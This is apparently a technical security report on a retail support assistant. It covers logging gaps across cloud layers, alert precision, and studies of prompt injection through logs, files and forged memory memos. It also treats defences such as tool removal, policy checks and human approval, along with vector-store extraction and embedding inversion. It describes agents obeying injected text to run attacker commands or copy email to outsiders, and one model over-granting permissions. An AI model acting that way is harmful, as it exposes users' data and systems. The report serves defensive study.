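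Flow logs in the default format can record the address of the node a pod runs on instead of the pod's own address. The operator has to choose a custom format to get the pod's address. Pods are also temporary, so an investigator needs to know which pod had that address when the traffic was logged.

AWS has closed part of this gap. In June, it announced in *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026) that flow logs can include customers' own labels for machines and network interfaces, and can identify the next interface on a connection's path. Staff no longer have to look up these details elsewhere. But many pods can share one machine, so the labels may not identify the pod behind a connection. Flow logs also omit the next interface for traffic that leaves through an internet gateway, a common route out of the network.

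### Encryption, sampling and retention

Flow logs contain no message text, so encryption doesn't reduce what they record. A company could copy packets to capture the text, but the assistant encrypts its traffic to the model provider and to object storage, so the copies are unreadable without the keys. A tool that inspects prompts has to work inside the application or at a point where the company decrypts the traffic.

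A flow log can show that traffic went to AWS's object storage, but not whose bucket received the file, so exporting a file to the retailer's bucket can produce nearly the same record as exporting it to the attacker's.

Logs also omit events for reasons unrelated to the attack. AWS's DNS service caches recent answers, and AWS's *Resolver query logging* (2025) explains that it logs only the queries it cannot answer from the cache. The assistant looks up the same few names all day, so most of its lookups are not logged. When Kubernetes sends audit events to an outside service, by default it buffers up to 10,000 and drops events if the buffer overflows. AWS may skip some flow records when capacity is short. Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* says operators can leave descriptive fields out of its flow logs to save storage costs. The monitoring company SigNoz describes flow logs with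 a default secondary sampling rate of 50%. These losses multiply when an investigation needs two sources. If two logs each kept a random half of events, only a quarter of events would appear in both.

Different retention periods cause a similar problem over a longer time. On a self-managed cluster, settings for age, number and size determine when Kubernetes deletes old audit files, and other logs have their own limits. The hostile ticket can stay in the vector store for months before a search returns it. If the retailer keeps application logs for 30 days and cloud logs for a year, an investigator who discovers the export after two months will find the role's activity but not the conversation that caused it.

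### Who owns the logs

At a company like the retailer, developers might keep the prompt log, while a platform team keeps the Kubernetes log, network engineers keep the flow logs and a security team keeps the CloudTrail logs. Each team chooses what to collect based on its own costs and problems. Developers also have a good reason to restrict access to prompts, which contain customers' addresses and complaints. A security analyst who receives an alert about a large transfer may therefore be unable to read the prompt log, the only log that would show what caused it.

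Ben Naim estimates that an analyst needs 30 to 45 minutes to assemble the records by hand, while the attack takes less than 30 seconds. These are a vendor's figures with no supporting data, but a gap that large is plausible when the analyst has to ask three other teams for help. Several products and research methods join the records automatically.

### A worked example of precision and recall

Joining records also affects how many false alarms staff receive. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that cause an alert. Suppose a company runs 100 assistants like the retailer's, and managers use the assistants' export tools 2,000 times a month in total. An attack causes one more call each month. An alert on every call would catch the attack, giving 100% recall, but precision would be 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%.

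The company can instead require two more signals before it raises an alert. One might be a classifier that detects an instruction in the retrieved text, using the application log. The other might be an unusually large transfer in the flow log. Assume that each signal appears in 80% of attacks and in 1% of legitimate exports, and that the two are independent. The expected numbers of alerts each month are then

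true alerts: 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

false alerts: 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.2

and precision is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.2), or about 76%. Staff would see a false alarm roughly once every five months.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts a month | False alerts a month | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every export | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 100% |
| Export with one signal | 0.8 | 20 | 4% | 80% |
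| Export with two independent signals | 0.64 | 0.2 | 76% | 64% |
| Export with two signals that appear on the same legitimate calls | 0.64 | 20 | 3% | 64% |
| Two independent signals, but only half the events can be joined | 0.32 | 0.1 | 76% | 32% |

Almost all the improvement comes from the two signals being independent. Suppose the company replaced the classifier with the runtime sensor's measure of how much data the export read. A manager who exports ten years of orders for an audit would cause both a large read and a large transfer. If both signals appear on the same 1% of legitimate calls, the second removes no false alerts, and precision falls to about 3%. This is slightly worse than using one signal, because requiring the second still misses some attacks.

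The last row shows how missing identifiers reduce recall. The rule works only if software can link the flagged conversation and the large transfer to the same export. If it can do so for half of all events, and raises no alert for the rest, recall falls from 64% to 32%. Precision stays at 76% because the number of false alerts also halves. A team that measures only precision would not notice that it was missing half of the attacks it used to catch.

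All these inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With one attack a year instead of one a month, precision under the two-signal rule would fall from 76% to about 21%, because legitimate calls would still trigger just as many false alarms. An attacker who knew the rule could export records in small batches to avoid the second signal.

### Strong signals from a single layer

Some events need no corroboration because they almost never happen for a legitimate reason. For example, a role that exists only for the support assistant's pod should never be used from an address outside the company's network. CloudTrail records the caller's address, so it can reveal that someone stole the role's credentials through the metadata service, even though the flow logs omit the theft itself. AWS sells GuardDuty, which searches CloudTrail for suspicious behavior, such as a user logging in from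 a new location and removing a model's content filters.

The signal works if the company knows its own outgoing addresses, CloudTrail is recording the type of request the attacker makes, and the attacker uses the stolen credentials elsewhere. An attacker who can run code in the pod may prefer to use them there, where requests come from one of the company's own addresses.

A new privileged container can be an equally strong signal. The support assistant never creates pods, so an audit record of its service account requesting a privileged container deserves an immediate response. The signal is weaker across a whole cluster, because network software and runtime sensors often need privileged containers. It is most useful where the list of such programs is short and rarely changes, and where the audit policy records the request body.

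Ben Naim's article also supports this view. In another of its cases, a coding assistant runs generated code that reads its service-account token, contacts the API server and writes a program to a storage volume that other pods share. Ben Naim calls the runtime sensor's signals strong in this case. The article's summary says that Kubernetes' own records didn't help in any of its cases, but the detailed account says that tight permissions would make the probing of the API server visible. The usefulness of runtime signals depends on the application, because a new process is routine for a coding assistant but alarming in a pod that only answers questions about orders.

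Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022) provide experimental evidence for relying on one source, network flows, in *Learning State Machines to Monitor and Detect Anomalies on a Kubernetes Cluster*. They recorded flows on a test cluster and built a model of the normal order of events. The model assigns a probability to each new sequence, and improbable sequences raise an alarm. The method detected the attacks they launched with a balanced accuracy of 99.2%, the average of the share of attacks it caught and the share of normal activity it correctly passed.

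That is a strong result for attacks that change how programs communicate, but it would not apply directly to record export. The injected export uses the same connections as a manager's export, so the sequence may not be improbable. Precision would also be lower when attacks are rare. If the detector caught 99.2% of attacks and correctly passed 99.2% of legitimate exports, the 2,000 legitimate exports would produce 16 false alarms for each attack caught, a precision of about 6%.

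The best single signal of the main attack is a record-export call in a customer's conversation, which appears in the application log. Only managers should use the export tool, so this should never happen. But an application that can recognise such a call can also refuse it, and the alert would then record only blocked attempts.

The cloud and cluster signals reveal an intrusion but don't identify the text that started it. Staff might revoke the stolen credentials and delete the privileged pod but leave the hostile ticket in the vector store, where the next similar question could retrieve it. To find and remove the ticket, they need the application's record of which passages the model received.

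## Experiments on turning injected text into privileged tool calls

A hostile ticket in the vector store causes harm only when the model responds by making the tool call the attacker wants. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting instructions in the text an agent reads, giving the agent simulated or isolated tools, and counting the calls it makes. Several researchers did this in 2026 with agents that could run commands or send email.

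### Instructions hidden in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them. An attacker can often write to these logs without access to the cloud account. When a customer's input makes an application fail, the application typically copies the input into its error message, which the agent later reads in the logs.

Shah placed 42 test texts in real AWS resources, surrounded by ordinary log content. The texts covered five kinds of log: application logs, error reports, build output, records of cloud requests, and logs from AWS's Lambda service, which runs short programs on demand. Ten texts were harmless, and the other 32 contained an instruction to do something like widen a role's permissions, send data out or run the attacker's code. Some of the instructions were obvious, while others looked like routine repair steps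 and cited an invented company procedure.

Each of the eight models had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The command tools recorded commands without running them. Shah ran every text five times per model under each of three system prompts, which gave 160 attack trials per model for each prompt. The "active" prompt told the agent it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should not carry out any fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out fixes directly. A trial counted as a hijack if the first dangerous command matched the injected one word for word.

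| Model | Hijacked, active prompt | Hijacked, passive prompt | Any dangerous command, hostile logs, active prompt | Any dangerous command, harmless logs, active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
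| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Under the active prompt, six of the eight models issued commands that would have run the attacker's code, but the two Claude models never did. The wording of the attack also mattered. GPT-4o resisted one obvious text in all five trials and followed one disguised text in all five. Repeated trials of the same text therefore tend to give the same result, so the 160 trials provide less information than 160 different attacks would.

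Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of its 160 active trials, but in 31 it ran a dangerous command that it had come up with itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one injected command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

Shah also ran the logs through commercial prompt injection filters. Microsoft's caught 1 of the 32 hostile texts and Google's caught none. Amazon's did not inspect tool results, so it could not catch any. The filters did detect the same instructions without the surrounding log format, which suggests that timestamps and service names made the text look legitimate. A filter's score on bare attack text therefore does not reliably predict how well it would protect an agent that reads logs or old tickets.

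### What the harmless logs change

The ten harmless texts contained realistic errors, and some described repairs that staff had already finished. Llama 3.3 70B still ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 active trials on them. It often carried out commands it found in logs, whether or not an attacker had written them. Its 99.4% rate of dangerous commands on hostile logs therefore partly reflects a general tendency to run dangerous commands. The 86.2% hijack rate is better evidence of attacker control because it counts only exact copies of the injected command, but the model's habit of running logged commands probably contributes to that rate too.

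Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on hostile ones (15.6%), so its overall rate on hostile logs shows no effect of the attack, but its 8.8% hijack rate does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command, but it ran dangerous commands in 19.4% of hostile trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the hostile text probably influenced it indirectly. These comparisons are rough because Shah used only ten harmless texts and identified dangerous commands by unvalidated pattern matching.

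Shah's command tools accepted anything the model wrote. Many production agents have narrower tools, and Shah considers the results an upper limit on the impact for those agents. For example, the retailer's record-export tool can't change a role's permissions, no matter how often the model follows an injected instruction.

### Differences between tasks and models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on up to 40 software tasks in isolated containers, with 56 kinds of attack planted in file names, file contents, settings files, command output and archives. The agent could run one shell command per turn. Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% as judged by a model and 15.4% as measured by automatic checks for physical traces, such as a changed file.

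Nguyen and colleagues recorded where the agent met each injection, but they report success by model, task and type of harm rather than by location. Average success rates by task ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing job to 51.6% for a technical-writing job. In the five tasks they examined for their high rates, the instructions told the agent to read surrounding material before acting, much as a support assistant searches old tickets. They did not compare these tasks with matched low-rate ones, so the reading may not be the cause of the high rates.

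Rates by model ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Sonnet's rate is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks and also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

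In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied. The sample was chosen to include many disputed cases, so this error rate may not hold for all the runs, but the true average could well be higher than 19.6%.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again. Some of the drop may be chance, because the attacks were chosen for having already worked once, but the drop is large enough that a success rate from one harness shouldn't be applied to another.

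### A model that looked safe until it had to send an email

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) separates storing an injected instruction from later acting on it, which most tests combine. In the first session, the agent retrieved a forged compliance memo requiring it to copy all outgoing email to an outside address, and it could save this rule in its long-term memory. Leong then erased the conversation and ran two unrelated sessions. In the fourth session, a user asked for a draft of a project status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

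Leong tested 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seven sent data to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed safe, with no successful attacks in 40 runs each, but they had usually stored the attacker's address. They sent only one email in total across those 120 runs, because the user had asked for a draft and supplied nothing to put in it.

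Leong therefore ran the test again with a user who supplied three project updates and asked the agent to send the email.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, draft requested | Attacks that succeeded, sending requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The models added the attacker to an email that also went to the proper recipient. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the result depended on what they had stored in memory. They sent data to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs in which memory held a plain forwarding rule, and in none of the other 23, including those in which the model had stored a warning or a note to verify the rule. Leong changed both the content and the request to send, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it shows that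 the earlier zeros were not evidence of resistance.

Two other faults in the project had made models look safer than they were. An early round of tests found no successful attacks in 210 runs, but the hostile memo had not been in the document store. Later, a bug in the memory tool discarded the stored rule. GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs with the bug, but sent data in all ten runs without it. Anyone who gets a zero in such a test should first confirm that the hostile text reached the model and that the task gave the model a reason to use the dangerous tool. The retailer could get a false zero by testing its assistant only with warranty questions, because the attack might work best when a manager wants an export.

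### Newer models

Models change within months. Shah tested Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 in July, and by December The Standard was calling Opus 5.5 the company's flagship. Some newer models are harder to hijack. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, the model with no hijacks in LogJack. But newer models are not always more resistant. In Leong's tests, the attack succeeded in 1 of 10 runs with GPT-5, all 10 with GPT-5.1 and 5 of 10 with GPT-5.2.

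Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best recent results, from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injections ten times each against coding agents with browser access. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions. Without that check, the average success rate was 0.09%. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with its own automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

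Anthropic sells one of the products in the comparison, though it did not see the scenarios beforehand. More importantly, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could adjust the text for each target might do better. Also, ten runs of the same attack don't count as ten separate attacks, so the sample size is 72 scenarios. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind.

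Success rates also depend on the interface. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 found no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, a success would have been almost certain, so every attempt against some targets evidently failed. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

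The security company NeuralTrust reports a smaller difference in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors, which link it to outside services, and 0.910 for resisting injections through function calls (tool calls).

A model that resists severe attacks can still follow a less harmful one. Reco, which sells security software, planted an instruction in a sales record that Claude Fable 5 was reading for a user. Although the system prompt prohibited following instructions in records, the model looked up an unrelated company's deal. Trajectory Labs might not have counted this lookup, because it counted only attacks that would have led to irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data. Reco gave no success rate, but its example shows that an attacker may only need to change the argument passed to an ordinary tool.

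### Choosing among many tools

These experiments provide little evidence about whether models are more or less likely to misuse a tool they seldom need, because none of the three varied how often the normal work required a tool. LogJack gave its agents five tools, INFUSE gave its agents one general shell, and Leong's tests of commercial models used eight tools. Models might misuse seldom-needed tools less often if they prefer familiar actions, but an injected instruction can ask for the exact action the attacker wants, as those in LogJack did.

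In one of Leong's checks, removing a tool that the models weren't using changed which other actions they chose. A test with five tools may therefore not show how an assistant with 50 would behave. The retailer would have to test its assistant with the same tool list it uses in customer conversations, including record export.

Models may also grant more access than a task needs without any attack. Anthropic describes an internal case where an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the model tried to grant a role with full administrative control. An automatic check blocked it. If the software had allowed only a short list of limited roles, the mistake would have been impossible.

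### Forbidding a tool and removing it

The easiest control to add is a prohibition in the system prompt, which is worth including although its effect depends on the model. Shah's passive prompt cut the hijack rate to below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. In a set of difficult cases from INFUSE, repeated reminders to follow only the user's original task reduced successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. But when Leong told two models not to act on email rules from memory, GPT-5.1 followed the instruction in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none. A similar warning had no effect on the seven open-weight models whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce.

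Removing the tool works even if the model disobeys its instructions. Shah points out that a debugging agent that can only read cannot change permissions or run an attacker's program. Similarly, the retailer could remove record export from the tools available in customers' conversations.

Removing a tool stops the attack only if no other tool can do the same job. When Leong removed the tool that recalls saved notes, the seven open-weight models stopped sending data to the attacker. GPT-5.1 instead searched the document store, found the forged memo again and sent the data in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong removed the search tool as well, it sent nothing in 285 runs. Leong collected these runs before fixing the memory bug, so the exact rates are uncertain, but according to the logs, every successful attack used the document search. If the retailer removed record export but kept a tool that runs code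 under the same execution role, an attacker might use the code to read the same records.

Narrower permissions are harder to test fairly. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two published systems, Progent and CaMeL, that limit an agent to the actions its task requires. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and with Progent the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The researchers also measured task completion with Progent on four models, and it fell by about two-thirds or more on three of them.

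Those results are weak evidence against narrow permissions in general. The agents had a single shell tool, and it is difficult to write a list of shell commands that allows a software task but excludes every attack. It is much easier to restrict an order-lookup tool so that it accepts only the logged-in customer's order numbers. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own versions of the two systems. Their measure may also understate the benefit, since the judge could count an agent as compromised for adopting the attacker's goal even if the restriction blocked the harmful command.

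### A policy check on every call

Software can also check each tool call against written rules before running it. AWS made one such service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). AgentCore Gateway receives the model's calls and allows or refuses each one according to the rules. The rules are outside the agent's code, so injected text cannot rewrite them. AWS says the service blocks every call unless a rule allows it, but it covers only calls that go through the gateway.

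The retailer could write a rule that allows records to be exported only when a support manager has logged in, and only to the company's own storage. This would stop an attack launched from a customer's conversation, even if the model followed the hostile ticket every time. The rule would have to take the manager's identity from the login session, because an attacker could forge anything the model writes.

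Cedar, the language for these rules, evaluates each request separately. InfoQ (2026) notes that this makes rules easier to audit but leaves them unable to describe a sequence of actions. If a manager asks the assistant a question and the search returns the hostile ticket, an export call would come from the manager's session and satisfy the rule. To stop it, the software would need to keep a record that the conversation already contained a customer's text. According to InfoQ, AWS released open-source software in August for rules that depend on earlier actions, and AgentCore Policy supports it.

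In December, AWS announced Greenlight, a preview service that helps companies write and check these rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), the service denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before staff approve a rule, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

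The logic can cover every case in the model of the system, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. But Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Bice of AWS acknowledged the proof applies only to the rules and system a company has specified. If the retailer's rules allowed exports in customers' conversations, Greenlight could prove that the assistant followed those rules. Past calls would also contain very few legitimate exports to use in drafting rules.

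Help Net Security names companies that plan to use Greenlight but reports no test of it against injected text. The case for a check outside the model therefore rests mainly on its design rather than on test results. That case is strong for calls that a clear rule forbids, but much weaker when the attack uses a call that the user might legitimately make.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that agents refused without an explanation try to reach the same goal in other ways, Clubic reports. He found that agents did better when the refusal included a reason. It is safer to assume that an agent that has been prompt-injected will try every remaining tool, so the rules have to cover all of them.

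### Human approval

Guidance on agents often recommends asking a person to approve risky actions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists data exports among the actions that should always require approval. Brandwine argues that reviewers are careful at first but become less attentive as requests accumulate, much as hospital staff stop reacting to frequent false alarms.

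To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse an agent's commands during a coding task. At one point the software replaced an approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

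Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little, because they refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. The study favours a feature that Anthropic wanted to make standard. The testers were also not protecting their own systems, so real employees might be more careful, although Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of such requests in ordinary work.

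Fatigue explains only part of the failure. People approved more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests is not enough. They may do better with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of individual requests, although many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety.

Approval should work better for the retailer's few exports a month, especially if each request goes to the manager who supposedly made it. The manager would only have to say whether they had asked for that file, rather than judge whether a technical command was dangerous.

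## Experiments on taking data from a vector store

Human approval is impractical for the assistant's document searches because they run in nearly every conversation. These searches read the same closed tickets as the export tool, so an attacker may not need the export tool to get them.

### How a search chooses passages

A program called an embedding model produces the lists of numbers, or vectors, that the assistant's search compares. The vector store measures how close the question's vector q is to each passage's vector p, usually by cosine similarity:

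cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The store computes q · p by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results. ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the vectors' lengths, each the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The store returns the k passages with the highest similarity.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a cracked screen, and the question's vector is (4, 3), which has length 5.

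| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's closed ticket about a cracked screen | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
| Warranty section of the manual | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| This customer's own closed ticket about a repair | (5, 12) | 56 / (5 × 13) | 0.86 |
| Article on delivery times | (−3, 4) | 0 / (5 × 5) | 0 |

If k is 2, the context receives the other customer's ticket and the manual. Nothing in the formula depends on who owns a passage.

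### One credential for every customer

The store can't correct this by itself, because every search uses the same execution role, which can read all the tickets. Unless the developers add a condition to the search, each customer's question is compared with every customer's text.

Searches that don't check permissions can leak data often. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) describes a test in which software assembled 100,000 contexts from stored items without checking who was entitled to them. About 82% of the contexts contained at least one forbidden item. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), 52% of queries run without a permission check leaked data from another tenant (one of several customers who share a system). This test used artificial vectors that made different tenants' documents very similar (a similarity of about 0.95), so a store with more varied contents would probably leak less.

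### Filters after the search and in the prompt

Developers often add a permission check between the search and the model. *RAG Authorization*, part of the documentation for the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes this pattern. The search finds candidate passages, the software checks whether the user may view each one, and only the permitted passages go into the model's context.

In the example, this check would remove the other customer's ticket and leave the manual. But the customer's own ticket ranked third, so the search never returned it. The problem grows with the size of the store. If a customer may read 1% of the passages, and permission is unrelated to similarity, a search for five passages has a 0.99^5, or about 95%, chance of returning none that the customer may read.

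In *Securing the Agent*, filtering after the search let no forbidden passages through, but the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000. Developers can compensate by fetching more candidates to filter. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a filter that examined 20 candidates found as much as a check before the search, although each test included only eight distracting items.

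*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also raises a security objection to filtering after the search. It calls this the weakest of three common patterns, because the store has already returned the forbidden passage and only the filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defences, cites a study by Namboothiri in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That seems to contradict the zero in *Securing the Agent*, probably because the first study counted what the store returned and the second counted what got past the filter. A working filter protects the context, but a bug in it exposes everything the search returned.

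A filter that exists only in the prompt is much weaker, because the model receives the forbidden passages along with an instruction not to reveal them. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance against this design. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden." Even if the model follows the instruction, the application has already sent the other customer's ticket to the model provider.

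### Extraction by repeated questions

An attacker with an ordinary login can use the assistant to copy the vector store a few passages at a time. The hard part is asking sufficiently varied questions, since similar ones keep returning the same passages.

In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) automated the search for new questions. Their program sends a question that looks ordinary but also contains an instruction to reproduce the retrieved text. It picks out keywords from the reply, groups them into topics and estimates how common each topic is in the store. Its next question is about a topic that earlier questions have covered less. Lyu and colleagues tested the program on stores of medical conversations, company emails and artificial financial records, each returning three passages per search.

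Using 250 questions and no prior knowledge of the subject, the program obtained 594 different passages from the medical store when the assistant used Llama 2, a model from 2023. In the email test, the attacker looked for personal details and obtained some with 86.4% of questions. The passage count is approximate at best, because the reported total for the same experiment is 1,182 leaked passages including repeats, but 250 searches for three passages each can return only 750.

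Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks on four datasets. One of their measures divides the number of different target passages that an attack reached by the total number of passages its searches returned. A common defence is a similarity threshold, which discards passages that match a question poorly. Four of the attacks illustrate its effect:

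| How the attack writes its queries | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Computed strings of words, aimed far from earlier finds | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Text that continues passages already found | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary-looking questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

The threshold works well against computed strings, which resemble nothing in the store, but does little against ordinary-looking questions. The score for these questions even rises, probably because the measure divides by the number of returned passages, which the threshold reduces. The questions also got past a classifier that blocked most of the other attacks, because they contain no instruction to copy anything.

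When an attacker asks ordinary-looking questions, the model answers in its own words, which protects the wording of a document but often not the facts in it. Liu and colleagues built a test system with 192 documents and a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The filter eliminated long verbatim copies, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B within three questions, compared with 3.3% after one. A paraphrase that revealed the addresses and complaints of the retailer's customers would harm them almost as much as a verbatim copy.

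These experiments used models that are no longer current, and newer ones may refuse more of the explicit requests to copy. Refusal is less likely to help against plausible questions about a product fault, because the assistant is supposed to answer them.

### Why the searches look like ordinary load

If the assistant handles one conversation a second and each needs one search, it runs 3,600 searches an hour. An attacker's 250 questions would add about 7% to one hour's searches, or 0.3% to a day's. A sale or a faulty product could easily cause a larger rise. The attacker's searches also come from the same pod and role as everyone else's, and they are varied enough to look like questions from many customers.

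*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for many small variations of one sentence, where successive vectors are more than 0.99 similar. This check can reveal someone trying to reconstruct a particular text, but it would miss an attack like ALDEN, which avoids repetition. A better signal for the retailer would be the number of other customers' tickets that one login has retrieved. The application would have to keep this count, and an attacker could still divide the questions among several accounts.

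### Reading the store directly

An attacker who steals the role's credentials, for example by running code in the pod, can query the store without going through the model, so prompt filters and refusals don't stop them. The threat analysis in *VectorSmuggle* (2026) explains that a stolen read credential lets an attacker run similarity searches and copy the whole collection. If the application's code adds the permission check, the attacker can leave it out.

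A controlled experiment would add little, since a valid read credential is meant to return data. Databases that their owners left open without a login provide more useful evidence, because they show what vector stores contain. UpGuard, a security company, surveyed 406 such databases running Chroma, a popular vector store. Most held experiments with little unique data, but some seemed to supply data to live chatbots.

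Orca Security, which sells software for finding exposed databases, found open stores containing medical records, home addresses and passwords. One held a company's support tickets, in which customers had sent staff their login details. Orca's researchers used those details to log in to customers' accounts on other services. Orca gives no counts, so its findings don't show how common this is. But a retailer that indexes old tickets could easily store passwords too.

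A vector store's credentials can also leak. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* describes CVE-2026-24477, a flaw in a program that connects models to documents. AnythingLLM versions before 1.10.0 revealed the store's API key through a setup address that required no login. PointGuard AI reports no confirmed exploitation.

### Reconstructing text from vectors

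Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its vector. It undermines the assumption of some companies that vectors reveal little when the original text is stored elsewhere. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested embedding inversion with a method called vec2text. One trained model guesses the text from the vector, and a second revises the guess using the difference between the guess's vector and the stolen one. The experiment allowed up to five revisions.

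They trained the models on about 8.8 million web passages. For OpenAI's embedding model, this took roughly 60 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (older open model) |
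|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates do not apply directly to support tickets, which are usually much longer than 80 characters. The health-related texts were prompts rather than patient records, and many may have used stock phrases that a model could partly guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how much their models would recover without the right vector, or how often the models recovered names or numbers. But a longer search might recover more. In 2023, the original vec2text study exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its best setting.

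The attacker also needs either some access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model. A newer method, Zero2Text, needs only the ability to send text to the embedding model, with no training of its own and no leaked pairs.

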